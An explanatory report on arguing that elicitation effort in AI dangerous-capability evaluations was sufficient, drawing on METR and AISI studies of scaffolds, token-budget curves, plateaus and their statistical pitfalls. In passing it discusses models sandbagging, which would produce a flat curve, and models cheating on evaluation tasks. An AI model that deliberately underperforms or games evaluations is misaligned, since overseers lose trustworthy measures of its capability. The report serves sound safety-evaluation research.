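# Arguing that elicitation effort was sufficient in AI capability evaluations

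## What a claim of sufficient elicitation asserts

AI developers and outside evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on such a test, by wording the task well, supplying tools, allowing more computation or training the model further. Evaluators can conclude from a poor result that a model is harmless only if they worked hard enough to make it do well. A sufficiency claim is the claim that they did, meaning that more elicitation, within a stated limit, would not change the evaluation's conclusion.

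In November 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates the autonomous capabilities of advanced AI models, published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might soon speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own. It tested the model on software tasks, having estimated how long each would take a human expert, and fitted a curve of success rate against that time. The curve crossed 50% at 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon. METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models in April 2026 was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and it judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger.

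METR then asked whether a different scaffold would have raised the score. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its context. METR tried two alternatives, and both seemed to do worse than its own, though it could not run them on exactly the same tasks. Its sufficiency claim was therefore that some other scaffold might well reach a longer horizon, but was unlikely to change the verdict.

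### Why a low score is not enough

Leaving aside luck, cheating and leaked answers, a measured score is a lower bound on capability, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it. It may have met what evaluators call a spurious failure, one with an easy general fix. METR found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model did not have, and excluding them raised its measured time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also lists refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure faults, which a person can clear by hand in a small evaluation but not across hundreds of tasks.

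To conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs an upper bound on its capabilities. Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a number the model will not exceed in a particular deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is more guarded, and treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. (OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).) AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, replies that the whole point of testing is to bound capability from above, and that a developer can do this by adding a safety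 buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would give.

A little notation makes the missing step visible. Let *s* be the measured score, *T* the threshold at which the conclusion would change, and *s\** the best score that any elicitation within the stated limit would reach. The evaluator observes that *s* < *T*. Safety requires that *s\** < *T*. The difference *s\** − *s* is the elicitation gap and *T* − *s* is the margin, so the sufficiency claim is the inequality

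*s\** − *s* < *T* − *s*.

A claim of sufficient elicitation asserts that better elicitation would not raise the model's score to the threshold. An evaluator who has fixed a threshold still can't tell from the score alone how high better elicitation could raise it, so every argument for sufficiency tries to bound that increase with other evidence. Only a score below the threshold needs such an argument, because a model that scores above it has demonstrated the capability, however little effort went into the test.

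Testing cannot prove that elicitation was sufficient. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) points out that prompting and fine-tuning often reveal new capabilities but cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal reason: a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, so a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) based on behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperates. A claim of sufficient elicitation can therefore assert only that the gap between measured and actual capability is very likely smaller than the margin allowed for it.

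### What elicitation consists of

Prompting covers the instructions, explanations and worked examples that the evaluator gives the model. Anwar and colleagues describe how a model that can add will also multiply if the prompt spells out the full procedure. They note that it is unclear whether such a prompt reveals an ability or teaches one. The difference hardly matters for misuse, since a misuser can write the same prompt.

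Scaffolding gives a model things it lacks by itself, such as memory, a command line, a web browser, or feedback from a second model. The choice of scaffold can change the measured result a good deal. METR estimated a time horizon of under an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the word pieces the model reads and writes, and raise it by letting the model reason for longer, take more steps or try again. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then.

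Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Clymer describes two ways to use it. A developer can train a general "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and then prompt it. Or the developer can train the model on tasks that resemble the dangerous one and test it on similar tasks held out of training.

### Four things the claim has to fix

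"The model cannot do this" is too vague to check. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of capability claims in academic papers, says that a claim that omits the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) asks evaluators to report every result alongside the claim it supports. For a claim of sufficient elicitation, that means specifying the conclusion and its margin, whose effort counts, what kinds of effort are allowed, and how long the claim should hold.

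The conclusion comes first because it sets the margin. METR's figures supported two different conclusions with very different room for error. Twenty hours is more than seven times 2 hours 42 minutes, so a better scaffold would have had to multiply the horizon sevenfold before anyone needed to worry about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself. METR's main concern, however, was what OpenAI might build over the following six months, and 20 hours is only about one and a half times the worst case in that forecast. Suppose better elicitation had doubled the measured horizon. The verdict on the model would have stood comfortably. The forecast, if it doubled in proportion, would have reached nearly 27 hours, beyond the level that METR had called safe. (METR placed the dangerous level somewhere above 20 hours, so both margins are minimums.)

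When a model is close to a capability threshold, further testing can change the conclusion. OpenAI at first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company reported that after more evidence and additional evaluations, it believed Astra met that level.

Claims of sufficient elicitation also differ in whose effort they cover. A claim about the evaluator's own effort means very little, because a third party with a better scaffold, more compute or different intuitions about the model can exceed it, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) observes. OpenAI's 2025 framework aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract. That is a better target, but it requires the developer to specify who the adversary is and what they could do. *Evaluating AI Providers'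 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this point because its framework named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agentic tool use but did not connect them to the efforts of any particular threat actor. The broadest claim covers the effort of the whole research community, and Clymer doubts that a developer can produce a stand-in for that.

The kinds of effort allowed should depend on how people will access the model. In a hypothetical case, a developer switches off a model's refusals, lets skilled evaluators prompt it and build scaffolds for it, and records 30% on a set of hacking tasks where 50% would count as dangerous. If customers will reach the model only through the developer's servers and can't fine-tune it, the evaluators have used every kind of effort open to a customer, and the 30% is relevant evidence for a claim limited to those kinds. If the developer instead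 publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can train the model on hacking exercises, and the 30% doesn't measure how much that training would add. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should likewise fine-tune the model if the company is going to release the weights.

Publishing weights also makes the last item, duration, much harder. Scaffolds and training methods improve, so a claim can become false within months even if the model doesn't change. Clymer proposes treating deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. This works while the developer holds the weights and can respond to a bad result. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, so the claim has to hold against methods that nobody has invented yet.

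METR limited its 2025 conclusion to six months and made it conditional on no sudden break in the trend. Its June 2026 evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed why the time limit was needed (METR, 2026). After discarding the attempts in which the model cheated, METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and did not consider this a robust measurement. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend because its time-horizon suite could no longer show a margin.

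### Bounding people and bounding the model

The discussion so far has assumed that a person is trying to get something from the model. Clymer calls elicitation for this case *human-bounding*: it puts an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation uses much the same techniques to put an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something in deployment "unlocks" behaviour that the evaluation did not bring out.

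Both bounds rely on substitution. To bound what people could do, the developer has a red team stand in for the misusers. Clymer imagines 100 full-time contractors in place of the likely pool of lone terrorists, so that the two groups can be compared on labour and skill. To bound what the model could do, the developer needs a substitute version of it, usually made by further training, that behaves at least as dangerously as the real model might if it had been holding back.

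The second substitution is harder to check. A model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, but Clymer is also concerned about "more boring failures". A model may have learned an aversion to harmful tasks that persists after helpful-only training. It may also imitate what a person would do when a very different strategy would work better for it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training a model to copy the humans might have made it perform worse. A hundred contractors could outmatch every plausible terrorist and still miss an ability that the model fails to show for one of these reasons, because the number of contractors is little evidence of whether the model performed at its best.

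In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) draw a similar distinction when discussing regulation. For misuse, they think developers may be able to justify assuming that elicitation was adequate, provided that evaluators get more access than the public does. For harm that a model causes autonomously, evaluators have to come close to the "true limit" of its capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could justify claiming to have done so.

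METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on both kinds of bound. Its scaffold comparison concerned what people could get out of the model. To check whether the model was holding back, METR read its written reasoning and found no evidence of sandbagging, but described its own evidence as weak. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these assurances independently.

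### How an argument for sufficiency can fail

Philosophers call a fact that removes an argument's force a defeater, and they distinguish two kinds. Suppose you walk past a neighbour's house in the evening, see no lights and conclude that nobody is home. If you then spot the neighbour through the window, you have a *rebutting* defeater, because it shows that your conclusion is false. If you instead learn that the whole street has lost power, you have an *undercutting* defeater. The neighbour may well be out, but the windows would be dark either way, so they are no longer evidence that nobody is home.

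A new scaffold rebuts a claim of sufficient elicitation if it gets a supposedly harmless model past the threshold. Discovering that a fault in the test software cut off every long attempt undercuts the argument for the claim, because a capable model would have scored just as low. Undercutting defeaters are easier to overlook because they can exist without anyone demonstrating a dangerous capability.

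Evaluators defend sufficiency with four main arguments, often combining several. They plot the score against effort, usually measured in tokens, and point to a plateau where more effort brings little or no gain. They run ablations, adding, removing or changing one part of the set-up at a time, to find out how much the score depends on the prompt, tools or scaffold. Some assign a team to elicit the model's highest performance and report the team's results. Others state that they followed published elicitation guidelines.

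## Curves of score against test-time compute

If a model's score stops rising long before its token budget runs out, an evaluator has some reason to think a bigger budget would not help. This is probably the easiest argument for sufficiency to make, because the evaluator can plot the whole curve from existing runs.

### From single runs to a curve

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a hacking exercise and a budget of 10 million tokens, and the model first submits a correct answer after 3 million. That run counts as a failure at every budget below 3 million and as a success at every budget from 3 million up. A run that never succeeds counts as a failure at every budget. The evaluator scores many runs on many tasks this way, and the cumulative success curve plots the share of runs that count as successes at each budget.

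McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the general form. For run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the best score the run ever reaches and *κ*ᵢ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Then

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve *y*(*t*) is the mean of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all runs.

A curve built this way cannot fall, because a model keeps its credit even if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in each run, solve rates dropped on most of their benchmarks, because models sometimes reached a good answer and then made it worse.

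The low-budget end of the curve also needs care, because it comes from cutting long runs short after the fact. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, points out that such curves show when the recorded runs succeeded, not what an agent would do if told to work within each budget. A model told it had only a million tokens might hurry and do better than it does in the first million tokens of a long run.

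The horizontal axis is the budget allowed, not the number of tokens a run used. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding runs which used more tokens did not succeed more often. The cumulative curve can still rise steeply, because a run that has gone wrong keeps using tokens until something stops it. An evaluator who plots success against tokens used can therefore get a flat or falling line on tasks where a larger budget would help.

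### The slope at the cap

"Flat" needs a definition, and McFadyen and colleagues use the gain over the last doubling of the budget. If *cap* is the largest budget tested,

*g* = (*y*(*cap*) − *y*(*cap*/2)) / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, converts it to *g*, the gain per tenfold increase. They describe growth as weak when *g* is below 1 percentage point, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

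If the score kept rising at the same slope *g* beyond the cap, a budget *k* times the cap would add *g* × log₁₀(*k*) points. The claim of sufficient elicitation holds only if that is less than the margin, *T* − *s*. The hypothetical model scored 30% on hacking tasks where 50% would count as dangerous. If an attacker used a hundred times the evaluator's tokens, the model would score 32% with a slope of 1 and 48% with a slope of 9. With a slope of 12 it would score 54%, which is above the threshold.

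McFadyen and most of her co-authors work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. The team tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) and HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' checklists). Each model ran every task five times in each of two conditions. In both, it could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it was told only that its answer had been saved, while in the other it was told whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

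The caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. No model's context window can hold that much text, so the scaffold used context compaction. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, it replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The study also used AISI's existing data from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. Ten of them had used up to 50 million tokens per run on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. Five had used up to 100 million per run on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

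For each of the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues report how much the average score rose between the highest budget that other evaluators typically use and their own cap. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget over that range makes the gains comparable across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Budget range (tokens) | Mean gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
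| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.87 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.26 | 9.2 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.67 | 11.7 |

Raising the token budget from 7.3 million to 10 million added only 1.26 points on TerminalBench, but this is almost no evidence of a plateau because the budget grew only 1.37-fold. That is 0.137 of a tenfold step, so the gain is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase. All six models were still above the one-point standard at the cap, although according to the paper the benchmark has little headroom beyond typical budgets. An evaluator who reported only that the larger budget added about one point would be telling the truth, but could easily make a rising curve look flat.

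The clearest plateau in the study was on HealthBench, where all six models' scores flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier, while those of later models generally kept improving. On the capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models that attempted The Last Ones were also still improving. The oldest of the five seems to have got as far as it could, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the attack.

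### Cyber tasks at large budgets

Score plateaus have done most to justify small token budgets in cybersecurity, which is also where they have held up least well over time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026), the report of a joint testing exercise, simulated a range of token limits for two models. A much larger budget barely improved one model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The great majority of the two models' successes came within 2.5 million tokens. That evidence gave little reason to set a budget far above 2.5 million.

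Two months later, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported a different pattern. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, each reran part of their private task sets with older models and with models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one model response and any action the model takes. The newer models kept improving as the budget grew, while the older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

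AISI and Irregular could not say precisely how much of this came from the scaffold and how much from the model. But they used the same type of scaffold for old and new models, so the ability to make use of a long run seems to depend on the model.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* later expressed the effect as a time horizon at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, raising only the token budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased the estimate sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. METR's margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as large. The comparison is loose, because METR tested software tasks and had already allowed 32 million tokens. Still, it shows that an ordinary choice of budget can change an estimate by as much as a margin that looks generous.

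A developer who extrapolates from small-budget results would also forecast too low, because they would underestimate both current capability and its rate of growth. AISI's fitted trend in cyber horizons over the past year's models is about 60% steeper when it uses the 50-million-token estimates.

### Steep tasks, smooth averages

A model's average score over many tasks can rise smoothly with the token budget even when its success rate on each task rises steeply. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies little from run to run on a log scale. The curve for one task is therefore a steep S. Below a certain budget the model almost never succeeds, and somewhat above it the model succeeds about as often as it ever will.

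Steep curves for individual tasks can produce a gentle curve when averaged. In an invented example with ten tasks, a model needs 100,000 tokens to solve the easiest, and each later task takes twice as many as the one before, up to 51.2 million for the hardest. Each task goes from unsolved to solved almost at a single point, but the average score across the ten rises by 10 points with every doubling of tokens, which is a straight line on a log scale.

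Without the tasks that need 6.4 million, 12.8 million and 25.6 million tokens, the same model's curve would be flat from 3.2 million to just below 51.2 million. An evaluator with a cap of 20 million would measure *g* = 0 and report a plateau, although the model could solve another task with a larger budget. The flat stretch comes from a gap in the task set. A plateau is informative only if the set contains tasks that a somewhat more capable or more persistent model would solve in the flat range.

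Human completion time gives a rough way to check this. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Tokens grew nearly in proportion to human time. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. The trend has a lot of scatter, and human time is only a proxy for difficulty. But if the dangerous task would take an expert 20 hours, a curve that stops at 5 million tokens probably doesn't show whether the model can do it, however flat the curve is. AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

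This also changes how to interpret a rising curve. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models now use so many tokens. They may use more on a given task, or they may complete larger tasks, which take more work. Much of the rise at the right-hand end of AISI's curves seems to come from larger tasks. Those gains matter most for a threshold because they extend what the model can do, rather than making it slightly more reliable at tasks it could already do.

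Steep single-task curves also limit what short runs can show. If a task needs 20 million tokens, a 5-million-token run will fail however many times it is repeated. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical fit to 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens could distinguish successive generations of models, while the full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may therefore be enough to rank two models, but they are weak evidence for a ceiling on a model's capability.

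### How many runs a flat curve needs

Even when the measured curve is flat, the true success rate could still be rising by a surprising amount, because late successes are rare and evaluators make few runs. In another invented example, an evaluator makes 200 independent runs with a cap of 10 million tokens. None succeeds for the first time between 5 million and 10 million tokens, so the measured slope over that range is zero.

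If the true rate of late successes were 1.5%, the chance of seeing none in 200 runs would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence, the evaluator can exclude only rates above about 1.5%. A gain of 1.5 points over one doubling of compute is 1.5 / 0.30, or about 5 points per tenfold increase, so the flat curve is compatible with growth five times as fast as the one-point standard. Lowering the upper limit to 1 point per tenfold increase would take about 1,000 runs with no late successes.

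In practice the runs are not independent. Suppose the 200 runs were five attempts at each of 40 tasks. If the evaluator only wants to know about those 40 tasks, the calculation is still valid. But a safety claim is about hacking in general, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as the narrow spread found by Jorgensen and colleagues suggests. If all five attempts at each task always had the same outcome, the evaluator would have 40 observations rather than 200. The upper limit on late successes would then rise to about 7%, or 24 points per tenfold increase.

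For the hypothetical hacking model, an attacker with a hundred times the budget gains at most 10 points under the first limit but could gain 48 under the second, so the argument works only under the first.

The same arithmetic applies to the published plateaus. McFadyen and colleagues used 12 FrontierMath tasks, which gives 60 runs for each model in each condition. One late success in 60 runs adds 1.7 points to the score, a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. A model can therefore meet the one-point standard on FrontierMath only if it has no late successes, and even then its true slope could be as high as about 16 points.

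On SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs per model and condition, a model meets the standard with one late success but not with two. This may be why the results there show so little pattern, with Opus 4.5 exceeding the standard only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. McFadyen and colleagues reasonably present the standard as a descriptive convention, but an evaluator who wants to use it in a safety argument has to add error bars. AISI similarly warns that the samples in its work with Irregular were large enough to show that scores rose with budget but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, so more runs could shift the plateaus.

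### Other causes of a flat curve

Even with enough runs and well-chosen tasks, the score can stop rising for reasons unrelated to what the model can do. Each such reason is an undercutting defeater, because a capable model would have produced the same flat line.

Some plateaus come from limits that the evaluator forgot or did not report. Published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro stop a run after 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. If an evaluator raises the token budget to 30 million but keeps a 50-turn limit, most runs will end at around half a million tokens, and the turn limit will make the rest of the curve flat. Time limits have the same effect. Readers often can't check for these limits, because 42 of the 61 published sources on these benchmarks gave no token limit and 57 gave no turn limit.

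An agent may also stop before it has used all its turns. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) studied two openly available models on ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The agents ended more than nine in ten runs themselves with turns left, for example by declaring that further progress was infeasible. When the scaffold told them to continue, their average score was clearly higher. The gains shrank as the runs grew longer, but this slowdown came well after the point where the agents had first stopped.

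In McFadyen and colleagues' study, the software ended a run when a second model judged that three or more consecutive answers were equivalent. On HealthBench without feedback, every run ended this way before using its full budget of 10 million tokens. With feedback, 0.5% of runs used the full budget. The flat line from 16,000 to 10 million tokens, the best plateau available, therefore mostly reflects runs that had already ended. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, only 0.3% of runs reached the 30-million-token cap. About a third of runs used their whole budget on TerminalBench without feedback, the benchmark where every model was still improving.

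The repeated answers suggest that the models had run out of ideas, but they support only the narrower claim that these models, in this scaffold, converge after a few attempts. An evaluator who argues from a plateau that more tokens would not help should report how many of the unsuccessful runs were still working at the cap.

Agents also lose context in long runs, because each compaction replaces a detailed history with a summary that can be wrong. Kang and colleagues found summaries that recorded part of the attack as impossible when the agent had only failed to find a way to do it. Agents restarted from such summaries stopped sooner, and runs with such summaries achieved less, although in some of them the agent later did what the summary had ruled out. This association doesn't prove that the summaries caused the failures, since a stuck agent also tends to write pessimistic summaries, but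 changing how the scaffold handled the summaries did raise the scores.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of slowdown in *When Agents Slow Down*. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program, whose solutions get a score rather than a pass or fail. They rated each agent at each budget with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of having the better solution.

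The baseline is what the agent would gain by making repeated independent attempts and keeping the best one. If one side makes *n* attempts and the other makes *m*, all *n* + *m* attempts are equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first side has the best one are *n* to *m*. Ten times as many tokens allows ten times as many attempts, which gives odds of ten to one, or a gain of 400 Elo points, whatever the problem.

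All four agents were still improving at 100 million tokens. At small budgets, several of them beat the 400-point rate, which means they were building on their earlier work. After the first few compactions they fell to that rate or below it, and starting a new session then improved the score more than continuing the old one. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens finished 264 points ahead of a single session that used them all, and 355 points ahead of ten short ones. So when one long run slows down, the same budget can still produce a higher score if it is divided differently.

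HealthBench had the flattest curve of the benchmarks tested, but its solve rate rose from 50% to 78% when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget over ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Part of that rise may be spurious, because the model that graded the answers made large errors in both directions. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel on average, but a best-of-ten score favours answers that the grader overrated. Whoever uses the ten answers must also be able to tell which is best, which is easy for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked.

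A score that is still rising can look flat on either a linear or a log compute axis. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the curve appears to level off on a linear axis because the last doubling takes up half the width. On a log axis the same growth is a straight line, but a short final stretch, such as 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, is so narrow that almost any slope looks flat. Evaluators should report the slope with its uncertainty interval rather than rely on the plot.

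A plateau is also specific to the model it was measured on. On the capture-the-flag exercises, McFadyen and colleagues found that the gain per tenfold increase in tokens closely tracked release date across ten models, with newer models gaining more. AISI reports that one recent model's cyber horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a larger proportional increase than older models achieved. A developer who sets the budget where the previous model levelled off may stop the new one while its score is still rising.

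A curve of score against tokens shows the effect of only one kind of elicitation effort. A better scaffold or months of engineering could raise scores at every token budget, and a model that was deliberately underperforming would produce a flat curve.

### When a plateau deserves some weight

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) plots models' benchmark scores against the number of tokens used, grouping them by the half-year of their release. Returns diminished in every period, and past a certain number of tokens the scores stopped rising or fell. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a given amount of training limits what extra tokens can achieve. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but it is not the institute's official view.

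The finding is stronger evidence that plateaus occur in general than it is for any particular plateau. Each point on those curves averages the ten best models in a band of token use, so the curves compare different models rather than the same model on different budgets. A verbose, mediocre model can lower the right-hand end. Several of the benchmarks, such as GPQA and AIME, consist of exam questions rather than long tasks with tools. Scores also generally peaked at higher token counts over time, which agrees with AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large budgets.

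Comparisons with people support the same conclusion. In a July note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than humans' and considers this accurate for most tasks today. Liu and colleagues found that in a multi-day programming contest, the agents' scores levelled off within their runs, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them. These findings give some support to a claim that an agent will not manage a task that takes experts weeks of accumulated insight, but only for the agents tested.

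The objection that feedback inflates scores is stronger for some benchmarks than for others. A model told after each attempt whether it was right can keep guessing, and in real use it may not get that feedback. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to prevent such guessing, but repeated answers still added 25 points with feedback, compared with 9 without. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded, and the FrontierMath gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens was nearly the same in both conditions (11.9 and 11.4 points).

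AISI's cyber data all come from runs with feedback, which is realistic for cyber because an attacker can see whether an exploit has worked. Someone planning a biological weapon would get no such signal until an experiment failed, so in biology, scores from runs with feedback are more likely to overstate the danger. That error is on the cautious side, and the case that elicitation was sufficient is stronger if a model stays below the threshold even when it is told which of its answers are right.

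An evaluator arguing from cost accepts that scores would keep rising with a larger budget but claims that no attacker could afford it. Irregular proposes measuring this by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests that evaluators find the budget where cost per success is lowest and use that.

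That is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it can set the budget too low. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 100 runs at $10 each give 40 successes, and 100 runs at $100 each give 50. The larger budget raises the average cost per success from $25 to $200, but it also brings ten more successes at $900 each, which an attacker would gladly pay for a valuable target. The limit therefore has to come from the attacker's means and motives rather than from the budget with the lowest cost per success.

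An attacker could also afford to spend far more on a run than evaluators do today. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the same price per token, a run a hundred times as long would cost less than $6,000, which is within reach of a modest criminal group. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a widely used set of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year. Much of that drop comes from newer, more efficient models, so it overstates how fast any one model gets cheaper, but a limit stated in dollars will still cover more tokens each year.

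An evaluator can make the cost argument properly by naming the largest budget the attacker could plausibly spend and testing as close to it as possible. The evaluator then has to extrapolate only from the tested budget to that largest budget, using the upper error limit of the slope. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach (the hardest tasks it can solve) has stopped rising with more compute. Reach is a better measure than the average score because the average can stay flat while the model solves its first task of a more dangerous kind.

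## Scores raised by more engineering and training

An evaluator can also plot the score against engineering and training effort, with person-days or the number of changes tried on the horizontal axis. Much as before, the argument for sufficiency is that the team kept improving the set-up until the score stopped rising, so more work would not have changed the conclusion.

### Why an engineering curve can jump

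An evaluator can extend a token curve with money alone, by raising the cap and letting the same agent keep working. Each point on an engineering curve requires someone to think of something new to try. A flat stretch on an engineering curve may therefore mean that the model has reached its limit or that the team has run out of good ideas, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, gives a clear example. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, list six changes that its developers stacked one on top of another in a model with a billion parameters. The model solved 6.7% of the problems at the start. The first three changes took it to 6.6%, 7.7% and 6.8%. The fourth took it to 10.6% and the fifth to 12.4%, and the sixth left it at 12.2%. A team that stopped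 after three changes would have reported a plateau at about 7%, and the next two would have nearly doubled the score. (The developers may not have thought of the changes in that order, so they may never have seen this plateau themselves.)

A short run of failures is weak evidence that gains have stopped. Suppose each new idea for improving a hacking agent has an independent 5% chance of producing a large jump. A team that tries five ideas has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of seeing no jump and reporting that gains have stopped. If people outside the team then try fifty more ideas, the chance that at least one works is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Even after twenty failures in a row, the team could rule out only success rates above 14% per idea, at 95% confidence.

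People who work together tend to think of similar things, so one team's failures are weaker evidence about what an outsider might try than they would be if its ideas were independent. "We iterated until gains stopped" therefore supports a claim about that team in the time it had. The statement is more persuasive if the team also reports how many different kinds of change it tried and how much work it did after the last one that helped.

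### What past improvements were worth

Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate how much a missed idea can matter. They surveyed "post-training enhancements", which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. The techniques were tested on different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train the model before it was enhanced and *C′* is the training compute of an unenhanced model that scores as well as the enhanced one.

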